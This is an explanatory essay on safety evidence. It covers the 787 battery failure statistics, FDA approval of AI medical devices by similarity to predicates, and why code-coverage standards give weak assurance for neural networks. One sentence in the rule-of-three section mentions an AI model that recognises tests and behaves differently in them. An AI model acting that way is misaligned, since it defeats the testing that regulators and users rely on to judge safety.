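By the second failure, the 50 aircraft in service had flown 51,662 hours. At Boeing's predicted rate of one venting event in 10 million hours, the expected number of events was 51,662 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 0.0052, but two occurred.

If failures are independent and happen at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Writing λ for the expected number, the chance of no events is e^(−λ) and the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ). The chance of two or more is therefore

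1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) ≈ λ²/2 = 0.0052²/2 ≈ 0.0000135,

or about 1 in 74,000. Each aircraft carried two of these batteries. If Boeing meant its rate to apply to each battery separately, the expected number doubles and the chance rises to about 1 in 19,000.

The failures may not have been independent, since both aircraft were based in Tokyo during a cold winter and a manufacturing fault could affect many batteries at once. But clustering alone would not make the prediction credible. Even if failures always came in pairs, an average of 0.0052 failures would mean a 0.0026 chance of a pair, or about 1 in 385.

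These figures give the chance of seeing so many failures if Boeing's prediction was correct, not the chance that it was correct. Investigators also concentrate on parts that fail, and an airliner has many parts with similar predictions. But even among 1,000 such parts, the chance that any would fail twice so early is only about 1 in 74, so it is much more plausible that the prediction was wrong.

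The observed rate was one event in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 7,000 hours to one in 215,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is more than 40 times what Boeing predicted.

### How much failure-free testing proves

A long enough record with no failures can support a claimed failure rate. If the true rate is r per hour, the chance of completing n hours without a failure is e^(−rn). When this chance falls below 5%, a tester who has seen no failures can reject that rate, and any higher one, with 95% confidence. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest rate consistent with the record is about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three.

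To support a rate of one in 10 million hours, Boeing would have needed 30 million hours without a venting event. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 12 hours a day, would take about 137 years to accumulate them.

A 787 battery has eight cells, so 30 million battery hours are 240 million cell hours. GS Yuasa's 14,000 industrial cells could reach that total in about two years of continuous operation. The sample was therefore large enough to be useful, provided that the industrial cells were a good guide to the ones on the aircraft.

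The rule of three works only if the test conditions resemble use in every respect that affects failure, which may not hold for an AI model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's method was normal for parts under similar stress, but found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell were used. For example, a battery on the ground does not go through repeated changes of altitude. GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depended more on its mechanical design and manufacture than on its materials. Even if that was true, different use could cause failures that the industrial cells had never shown.

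The nail test was a much smaller sample, a single trial. One trial without spread rules out, with 95% confidence, only a probability of spread above 95%. If runaway spread nine times out of ten, GS Yuasa would still have had a one in ten chance of seeing the result it did. To show with 95% confidence that runaway spreads less than a tenth of the time, it would have needed 29 trials in a row without spread, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Even 29 such trials on cool, ungrounded batteries would have provided little evidence about a hot, grounded one.

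Tests are more practical for finding out what a failure does than for proving that it is rare. Engineers can use a nail or a heater to make a cell fail right away instead of waiting 137 years for a failure. The NTSB therefore recommended that manufacturers install a battery as it would be on the aircraft, force a cell into thermal runaway under the conditions that produce the worst outcome, and show that the installation prevents any hazard.

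### A steel enclosure

The FAA let the 787 fly again in April 2013 after Boeing redesigned the battery and its installation. Boeing made cell failures less likely, partly by narrowing the operating voltage range and improving manufacturing checks. It added insulation between the cells to stop runaway from spreading. It also put the battery case in a sealed stainless steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. If a battery fails, a metal disc bursts and lets the heat and gas escape through the duct.

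The enclosure is a substitute for preventing runaway, and it can work even if prevention fails. On its own it would not satisfy Condition 2 as written, because a cell inside it can still overheat uncontrollably. But it does protect the aircraft and the people on board from a burning battery, which was presumably the condition's purpose. The NTSB notes that the original special conditions had not required this extra protection.

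A battery with the new design failed in January 2014 on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Tokyo. Maintenance staff saw smoke outside the cockpit. According to preliminary information, one cell had overheated and vented, and the enclosure had contained the electrolyte. This is encouraging evidence, though containing the failure of one cell is much easier than containing the failure of eight.

The main objection to the fix is that nobody knew what had caused the short circuits. The fire had destroyed too much of the Boston battery, and later tests did not identify the cause. The NTSB found several possible causes, including debris and wrinkles from GS Yuasa's manufacturing process, which the company's inspections could not reliably detect. Cold weather may also have contributed. Boeing could address the suspected causes, but it could not know whether it had removed the real one.

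Containment is attractive in this situation because engineers need to know less about what might start a fire in service. They can deliberately set off a whole battery and measure the heat, gas and pressure. But the rate of battery failures still matters, since the enclosure has to work every time a battery fails. Suppose batteries kept failing once in 26,000 hours. To keep uncontained fires below Boeing's limit of one in a billion hours, the enclosure could fail no more than once in about 38,000 battery failures. By the rule of three, proving this by trials alone would take more than 115,000 successes in a row. Engineers must instead rely on physical margins, such as how much more pressure the steel can withstand than a burning battery produces.

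An enclosure also can't replace the electricity that a failed battery would have supplied. The 787's main battery powers some equipment during other failures, so losing it could still matter even if the enclosure contained the fire.

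## Approval by similarity for AI medical devices

Medical devices in the US usually reach the market through comparison with an earlier product, like the comparison GS Yuasa made with its industrial cells. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a new device if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98% of the devices that need review before sale take it. Most of the others need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

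In 1976, Congress automatically put new kinds of device into class III, the highest-risk class, but allowed copies of devices already on sale to avoid it. An early FDA document, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, explains that judging equivalence too narrowly would delay useful devices and put new manufacturers at a disadvantage against established ones, while judging it too broadly would let devices with new uses or new risks avoid the stricter review.

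### The test for substantial equivalence

Under the test in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a new device must first have the same intended use as the predicate, the existing device it is compared with. A maker can't use a thermometer for detecting fever as the predicate for one that predicts ovulation.

The reviewer then compares the technology. If the two devices have the same technological characteristics, they are substantially equivalent. If they differ in materials, design, energy source or some other feature, the new device must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness", and the maker must submit data showing that it is as safe and effective as a device legally on the market. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but the route does not require tests on patients.

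An infrared ear thermometer uses different technology from a mercury one, but the main question is still how accurately it measures temperature, and accuracy data can answer that. A capsule that measures temperature from inside the gut might also get stuck there, a risk that mercury thermometers don't raise and that accuracy data can't assess.

A device that fails the test needs premarket approval, unless the maker persuades the FDA through the De Novo route that the risk is low or moderate. De Novo review has no predicate, so the FDA assesses the device's risks directly. Once the FDA has authorized a device by either the 510(k) or the De Novo route, later devices can use it as a predicate.

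Whether two devices seem similar depends largely on how broadly the reviewer words the question. "Does it help to find tumours?" applies equally to a tool that enlarges part of a scan for a radiologist and to a program that reads the scan on its own, but "What happens when nobody else looks at the scan?" applies only to the program.

### How small losses accumulate

Suppose a cancer test finds 90% of tumours, and a regulator accepts a new test as equivalent if it performs no more than 3% worse than its predicate. The second test may then find 0.97 × 90%, or 87.3%. If every later maker chooses the most recent test as its predicate and uses the full allowance, then after ten steps the share is

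0.97^10 × 90% ≈ 0.737 × 90% ≈ 66%.

Every comparison was within the limit, but the last test misses a third of the tumours and the original missed a tenth.

The US test has no 3% allowance, since a new device has to be as safe and effective as an existing one. But a study of ordinary size can't detect a loss that small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 AI devices. Fewer than half had a published sample size, and the median among those was 300. Even if all 300 patients had cancer, a test that finds 90% of tumours would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, which is more than the 2.7 points lost in the first step.

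Devices in a real chain do not necessarily get worse. Makers often improve their products, and if gains are as likely as losses, they partly cancel out. Ten independent changes of about 3% would typically leave the last device within about 10% of the first. A steady decline needs a cause, such as makers cutting costs as far as the limit allows each time. The regulator can prevent it by also comparing each new device with the first in the chain, or by setting a minimum standard for every device.

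### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

A device can also change in kind along a chain of predicates, which a single performance figure would not show. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the predicates of the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal socket. Its maker, DePuy, introduced it in the United States in 2005. The predicates spanned more than five decades and 95 devices, including 52 socket components.

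The clearance focused on three features: a porous surface for bone to grow into, the metal-on-metal joint, and a ball larger than those of the predicate total hips. Only the ASR XL combined all three. Comparing features one at a time misses how they interact. For instance, a larger ball slides further with every step, which may matter more when the socket is also metal and wear releases metal into the body.

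About 13% of patients needed repeat surgery within five years, and DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010. Repeat surgery was often at least four times as common with metal-on-metal hips as with traditional ones, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). In a passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the high rate was evident in Australia's joint registry after nine months. This is plausible, but a national registry can detect a difference that a trial of a few hundred patients would miss.

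Some of the ancestor devices were no longer in use because of poor results. As UCSF explains, even a recalled device can serve as a predicate if the maker withdrew it voluntarily and no court found it misbranded. Other manufacturers can therefore copy a bad design even after its maker has responsibly withdrawn it.

### The Institute of Medicine's criticism and the replies

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, reviewed the 510(k) route at the FDA's request. Its committee concluded that 510(k) clearance generally establishes similarity to an earlier device, not safety or effectiveness. Many of the original predicates were on sale before 1976, and nobody had systematically assessed them. The committee recommended replacing the route because it did not think adjustments could turn a test of similarity into a test of safety. It did not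 conclude that cleared devices were generally dangerous.

The FDA kept approval by similarity. Defenders of this route argue that doctors have used many predicate devices for decades, and that this experience is better evidence than a short trial. They are right about devices whose results were recorded, but without a registry or similar record, a long history may show only that few people complained.

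They also point to speed, because delay harms patients who would benefit from a new device. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI devices authorized in 2024 had a median review time of 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo. Part of the gap is presumably because a novel device takes more work to review under any procedure.

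A third defence is that the FDA and manufacturers recall only a small share of cleared devices. This is reassuring about faults that people notice, such as a pump that stops, but less so about a program that overlooks tumours, because the patient and doctor may never connect a late diagnosis with the software.

The two sides' main points are compatible. If a predicate is safe and the comparison is good, a new device that is at least as safe must be safe too. The Institute objects that the 510(k) route does not establish the predicate's safety. The FDA now describes its work on AI devices as more than a comparison. On its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, it says the listed devices have had "a focused review of the device's overall safety and effectiveness", including whether the studies suited the intended use.

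### AI devices and their predicates

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, mapped the predicate networks of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices originated from a device without AI in the first generation. The longest gaps since the last predicate with an AI component were in radiology and haematology, where that predicate dated from 2001. Tasks changed frequently along the chains, especially in radiology. A chain might begin with software that measures a lump a radiologist has marked, continue with software that finds lumps, and end with software that decides which patients' scans a radiologist should read first. Good results at measuring lumps are poor evidence that software can find them. The researchers saw this as a safety concern, though they found only a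 few recalls that might have affected the AI components.

The pattern continued in 2024. Almarie and colleagues found that 159 of the 168 AI devices authorized that year took the 510(k) route. They identified 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which did not use AI. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of ten comparisons takes about 22 years, but each device has little time to build a record before another maker relies on it.

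An AI device can reasonably be cleared by comparison with a predicate that has no AI. For example, a maker can compare a program that outlines organs on a scan with a doctor who outlines them using older software, as long as it tests both on the same images. The new measurements then provide nearly all the evidence, and the predicate mainly shows how good the result has to be.

### Clinical studies and recalls

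Few AI devices have public evidence that they improve patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device authorized up to December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. They searched using trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries and device names in the medical literature, so they could have missed some trials. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

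Two studies have examined whether devices without clinical studies are more likely to be recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

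About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that early failures may go undetected under this route. But many AI devices are recent, and a device on sale for only a year can't have a late recall, which raises this share.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. They also modelled the risk for a typical radiology device that combined software and hardware and had no reported safety problems.

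| Public information on a clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Modelled risk of recall in the first year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

In the raw figures, devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. Most of that gap disappears in the model, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Hardware may be one reason, since manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of standalone programs. The model also shrinks weak associations toward zero, so it could understate a real effect.

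The two studies cover many of the same devices, so the second is not an independent confirmation of the first. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether the manufacturer was publicly traded, which was strongly associated with recalls, while Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware instead. The evidence is consistent with clinical studies preventing some recalls, but it doesn't establish how many.

Both rely on public summaries. According to an FDA page on *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, applicants write most of the summaries, and a full submission often runs to thousands of pages. A device with no reported study may therefore have had one, but doctors deciding whether to buy it have only the summary.

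Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problems reported for recalled devices involved how people used them, including not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Comparing two programs on stored scans would not reveal these problems.

### Devices that change after clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before significantly changing a device. For software that the manufacturer expects to retrain, the FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the changes in advance. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They are still uncommon. Almarie and colleagues found them in the summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024.

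Suppose the maker of a fracture detector plans to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. The plan could name the test images, set the minimum share of fractures that a new version must find, and forbid the release of any version that falls short. A fixed minimum prevents the detector from getting 3% worse every year without a reviewer checking any of the changes, which could happen if the plan only compared each version with the previous one.

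Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to fit into the 510(k) test. By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The FDA has granted breakthrough status to a few generative AI devices, including two that draft reports on chest X-rays. This status speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

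Intended use is the first difficulty. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains that a generative AI device may accept open-ended questions, and that a conversation that begins with general information can end with advice to act. A patient might ask a chatbot what a drug is for and, ten messages later, whether to stop taking it. The maker could compare the first answer with a leaflet, but the answer about stopping the drug is closer to a consultation.

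In August 2026 the FDA asked for views in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes rating risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by the consequences of a wrong output. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that it drew hundreds of comments.

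The paper also proposes a competency assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its two parts. Benchmarking would test clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour on standard sets of questions. Clinical confirmation could then involve real patient records, actors playing patients, or a shadow deployment, in which the software would run on live cases without affecting care. Lenz objects that the paper leaves out how manufacturers should derive the pass mark.

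This approach would judge a device by its ability to do the job, which partly answers the Institute of Medicine's criticism. But an examination covers only a small part of medicine. It is a useful test of doctors because those who pass have usually also learned to recognize an emergency and ask for help. A model can pass without either ability, so clinical confirmation would have to test for them separately.

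The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it. A pilot programme called TEMPO already exempts some digital health products from premarket authorization while their makers collect data. One participant, Limbic, offers therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. Monitoring can limit how many patients a bad product harms only if someone checks enough of the conversations to notice the problem.

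Many manufacturers will build on a model that another company owns and can update. Under the proposal, the model's developer could file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to cite. The filing would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

### When similarity is good evidence

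Like any reference system, a predicate must have a good record and resemble the new device in whatever affects the hazard. European railway law sets similar conditions, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a comparison with "similarly safe or safer" models.

Suppose a fracture detector has five years of audited results in adults. Those results remain highly relevant if the maker changes only the file format of its reports, but they are much less relevant if the maker retrains it for children, even though it is still labeled as a fracture detector. Children's bones have growth plates, which can look like breaks on an X-ray, and the adult results contain no evidence about them.

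Versions of a program can be compared more precisely than hip implants because a manufacturer can run them on the same scans, whereas a surgeon can't fit two implants in the same joint. If the manufacturer keeps the first version, it can also check the newest one against the start of the chain.

Devices with equal scores can still differ in important ways. If an old and a new detector each find 900 of the same 1,000 fractures, they may miss the same 100 or an entirely different 100. In the second case, the new detector is worse if most of the fractures it newly misses are hip fractures in elderly patients and most of those it newly finds are broken toes.

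## Machine learning under standards written for programmed software

The FDA judges a fracture detector mainly by its results. Assessors of cars and aircraft also examine how engineers built the software, because a fault in braking or flight control may be too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. Two widely used standards for this are ISO 26262, for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and DO-178C, for software in aircraft. Both first appeared in 2011 and were written for programs that people code line by line. A neural network can fully meet some of their requirements without providing the assurance those requirements were meant to give.

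### What the standards require

A carmaker that follows ISO 26262 first lists hazardous events, such as the brakes coming on by themselves on a motorway. It gives each event a risk level from A to D, with D the highest, sets a goal for preventing the event, and derives more detailed requirements from that goal, which inherit its level. Part 6 of the standard lists methods for developing software and marks which it recommends or highly recommends at each level.

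DO-178C has the narrower aim of showing that software meets its requirements. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway explain in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that it assumes someone has already derived those requirements from a safety analysis of the aircraft. The FAA accepts conformance with DO-178C as one way to satisfy its rules. Developers may use a different method if the certifiers agree, and the payment card standard also allows substitutes.

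Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to a requirement. These links reveal requirements that nobody has implemented and code that nobody asked for. Reviewers also read the requirements and the code, and may notice that a requirement is wrong, which tests based on it would not reveal.

Testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program their tests have run. They base the tests on the requirements, so code that no test has run indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that does not belong in the program. The simplest measure is statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests have run.

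DO-178C requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A decision is a true-or-false expression that determines what the program does next, and its conditions are the separate facts it depends on. For full MC/DC, the tests must make every decision and every condition true at least once and false at least once, and show that each condition can change its decision's outcome on its own.

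Suppose a program applies the brakes if the radar and the camera both detect an obstacle, or if the driver presses the pedal. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Radar detects obstacle | Camera detects obstacle | Driver presses pedal | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Off |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | On |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the radar, 1 and 3 only in the camera, and 3 and 4 only in the pedal. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" between the radar and the camera, Test 1 could execute every statement in the program and still pass. Test 2 would reveal the mistake, because the camera alone would turn the brakes on.

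### Full coverage of a faulty network

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple functions, usually in several layers. Training sets the weights. The code that does this arithmetic can be very short, and it stays the same whatever the network has learned.

Consider a tiny network that should brake when a car is less than two seconds from hitting an obstacle. Its inputs are the closing speed s, in metres per second, and the gap g, in metres, so it should brake whenever g is less than 2s. Suppose training has produced two neurons and an output rule:

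h₁ = max(0, 2s − g)

h₂ = max(0, s − 20)

Brake if h₁ − 5h₂ > 0.

The first neuron does what the requirement asks. The second is active only above 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and it works against braking. As matrix multiplications, the whole network is three lines of code:

```
hidden = max(0, W1 · inputs + b1)
output = W2 · hidden
return output > 0
```

A tester tries a speed of 10 and a gap of 10. The neurons have values of 10 and 0, the output is 10, and the network correctly brakes. This input executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. The only decision is whether the output is above zero. A second test, with a speed of 10 and a gap of 50, gives an output of zero, and the network correctly does not brake. The two tests therefore achieve full MC/DC.

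At a speed of 30 and a gap of 20, the car is two-thirds of a second from a collision. The neurons have values of 40 and 10, and the output is 40 − 50 = −10, so the network does not brake.

A programmer could have written the same behaviour in the ordinary way:

```
margin = max(0, 2*speed - gap)
if speed > 20:
    margin = margin - 5*(speed - 20)
return margin > 0
```

Full statement coverage now requires a test above 20 metres per second, and a reviewer would ask which requirement the third line implements. The extra test might still miss the fault. For example, at a speed of 21 and a gap of 10, the margin is 27 and the car brakes. But measuring coverage has at least led the tester to the right part of the program.

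The network's fault is the weight of −5, which is data, not a statement in the code. Changing it to 0 would make the network brake correctly at every speed, but the code and the coverage figures would stay the same. Writing the "max" function as an explicit decision inside a loop that handles one neuron at a time would not help either. The first test would already exercise both outcomes of that decision, because one neuron is active and the other is not, and the same loop could run a network with a million neurons.

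A developer could therefore truthfully report full coverage and still tell an assessor almost nothing. Links between requirements and code have a similar problem. A reader can work out what h₂ does in this example, but *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) explains that in larger networks nobody can map the parameters of the intermediate layers to requirements.

### An early analysis of the car standard

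Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked which of the standard's software methods apply to machine learning. They counted 75 methods in Part 6, 34 for individual units of software and the rest for how the units fit together. They assumed developers would use machine learning only inside units and connect the units with ordinary code.

Some of the 34 methods apply unchanged. Testers can try extreme input values on a network just as they can on a program, because they need only the inputs and outputs. They can also inject faults by breaking connections or changing weights. Other methods, such as walk-throughs, in which engineers go through the code together, need adapting. About 40% do not apply at all. Many of the methods that apply unchanged are highly recommended, but mostly at the lower risk levels.

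The share of inapplicable methods does not measure how much protection is lost. One such method forbids using the same variable name for different things. A neural network has no variable names, so a developer can fairly mark the rule "not applicable". But the rule is meant to help people understand the software and find its bugs, and a network is usually harder to understand than a program with badly chosen names.

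Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard specify the intent of each method. For example, it could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques instead of particular naming rules. This would let developers use methods the drafters had not thought of, but someone would still have to decide which techniques to accept.

They also found assumptions in the standard that changing methods would not fix. One is that engineers will specify a component's behaviour completely, but nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian. Developers instead use a set of examples, which never covers every case. The standard also defines a hazard as something a malfunction causes, but a driver who stops watching the road because the automation works so well is in danger even though nothing has malfunctioned.

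A partial specification, such as that pedestrians are always less than nine feet tall, can help developers reject some false detections. For high-risk functions, Salay and colleagues suggested using several recognisers with different models and training data, or limiting the network to a set of actions already known to be safe. Like the steel enclosure around the 787's battery, these measures limit the consequences of a failure that engineers cannot rule out. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) later proposed adapting every requirement in Part 6 and adding new ones to fill gaps.

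### Neuron coverage as a substitute

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the network version of statement coverage. Full neuron coverage is much harder to reach than full statement coverage. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

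It would also improve the testing of the braking network. The tester's two inputs never activate h₂, so neuron coverage is 50%, and raising it requires a test above 20 metres per second. But the network passes the test at a speed of 21 and a gap of 10, which activates both neurons, so neuron coverage reaches 100% while the fault remains.

One finer measure divides the range of values each neuron took during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. This would make the tester try much higher speeds, which would probably reveal the fault in such a small network. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also describes versions of MC/DC for networks. One checks whether a change in the sign of one neuron can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

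Experiments on larger networks have mostly been discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined 100 networks and found that improving coverage did little for robustness, the ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the input. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended an earlier comparison of ways to generate tests, and found that searching for inputs that raised coverage uncovered failures less effectively than calculating which small changes to an input would most increase the network's error.

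*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) was more favourable, finding that neuron measures and measures that ignore the network's structure complement each other. Coverage may therefore still be useful alongside other tools. Much of this research concerns image classifiers and artificially altered pictures, so it may be a poor guide to the faults that cars meet on real roads. But a developer who claims that neuron coverage is equivalent to structural coverage needs evidence for that claim, and these experiments do not provide it.

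Activating a network's neurons, the substitute for running a program's statements, is probably a weaker test. A programmer normally writes a statement for a purpose, so a tester who runs it can check whether it serves that purpose. Because nobody wrote the neurons, a tester cannot tell which requirement to check by activating one.

### New standards in late 2026

More recent documents put less weight on the structure of the code and more on the data and the system's performance. The car industry got the first one, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It deals with inadequate outputs as well as engineering mistakes and hardware faults, so it covers a network that misses a pedestrian even though nothing has broken. It describes properties that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable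 risk remains, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers chose and labelled their data, whether the data represents the conditions of use, and how the system performs in service. It also holds that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations, which in effect makes equivalent safety the standard.

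EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they would limit how critical an AI system's function can be and rule out safety-related systems that continue to learn in service. Comments closed in March, but as of September EASA had not responded to them and a second proposal was still to come (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In June the agency also released a draft of further guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

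Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been developing an aviation standard for AI since 2019. They first reviewed why developers could not reliably use the existing standards for AI. In August 2025 their committee was aiming to publish the new standard, ED-324, in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Documents on its use and on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, regulators can deal with individual designs through special conditions until they finish this work, and EASA has been updating these conditions while it works on an AI system for detecting air traffic.

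Representative data makes a test result more relevant, but by the rule of three, supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. Developers still need a replacement for the old reviews and coverage measures, which could expose a fault before it caused a failure.

### The Overarching Properties

In December 2015 the FAA brought together government and industry specialists to look for a more general basis for approving aircraft systems. The working group that followed settled on three Overarching Properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, by NASA's Holloway (2019), explains them but is not official guidance.

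The property called Intent requires a correct and complete record of what the system should do, including everything that safety engineers and regulators need from it. Correctness requires the system to do what the record specifies under all foreseeable operating conditions, including abnormal ones. Innocuity requires that anything in the system that the record does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

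Two seconds may be too little time to stop on a wet road, in which case the braking network would lack Intent even if it followed the rule perfectly. It lacks Correctness because it does not brake at a speed of 30 and a gap of 20. It lacks Innocuity because the second neuron serves no requirement and prevents the car from braking.

Holloway warns against treating the properties as similar to the objectives in DO-178C. The properties describe the finished product, while most of the objectives concern what developers must do or check during development. But the properties help explain what those activities were for. Structural coverage, for instance, helped testers find code that no requirement called for, which matters for Innocuity. If a developer cannot use structural coverage for a network, an assessor can therefore ask how else they will show that it has no harmful extra behaviour, and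 the answer will be more informative than a coverage figure of 100%.

Deciding whether a product has the three properties is difficult. The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for this, but European case studies found deficiencies in both approaches it tried. The group then turned to requiring developers to present an explicit argument. Holloway also acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the properties are enough to justify approval.

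*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after landing. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The researchers assumed that a failure could be catastrophic. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not agency policy.

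Innocuity was hard to show because engineers cannot always identify the parts of a network and trace them to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead require developers to identify every way the network could contribute to an unsafe outcome and address each one in the network's requirements or elsewhere in the aircraft. A filter rejects images that differ too much from the training data, but the network may still misread an image that the filter correctly accepts, and nothing inside that part of the system can detect the error.

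The design therefore uses three cameras, each with its own perception system, so that the flight management system can compare their results and detect an error in one of them. But a faded centre line could mislead all three in the same way, and the comparison would not reveal the error. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to prove that developers have identified every possible failure. If they miss one, the argument for Innocuity no longer holds.

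### Whether the old standards make software safer

A developer who must match the protection of DO-178C might reasonably ask how much protection it gives. Graydon and Holloway organized a workshop on this question in 2014 and concluded that little was known about whether such standards work, or even what "work" should mean. Most of the requirements in these standards are only indirectly connected with safety. DO-178C, for example, requires tests to reach a specified structural coverage but does not directly measure how the software affects aircraft safety.

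Defenders reply that aviation software has an excellent service record. Graydon and Holloway agree but do not think this proves that the standards are responsible. Careful developers may both follow the standards and build safe software, and several people at the workshop thought the best teams would continue to build safe software without the standards. Nobody has measured how closely conformance correlates with safety. This would be hard because accidents are rare, the standards have changed over time, and some assessors are stricter than others. A standard that worked for older systems may also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

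The record is still good evidence that DO-178C and its predecessors, together with careful companies and experienced certifiers, can produce safe airliners, but it does not show how much each part contributes. Experts disagree about the value of MC/DC, and little public data exists to settle the question. An assessor therefore has no figure that a substitute for MC/DC must match.

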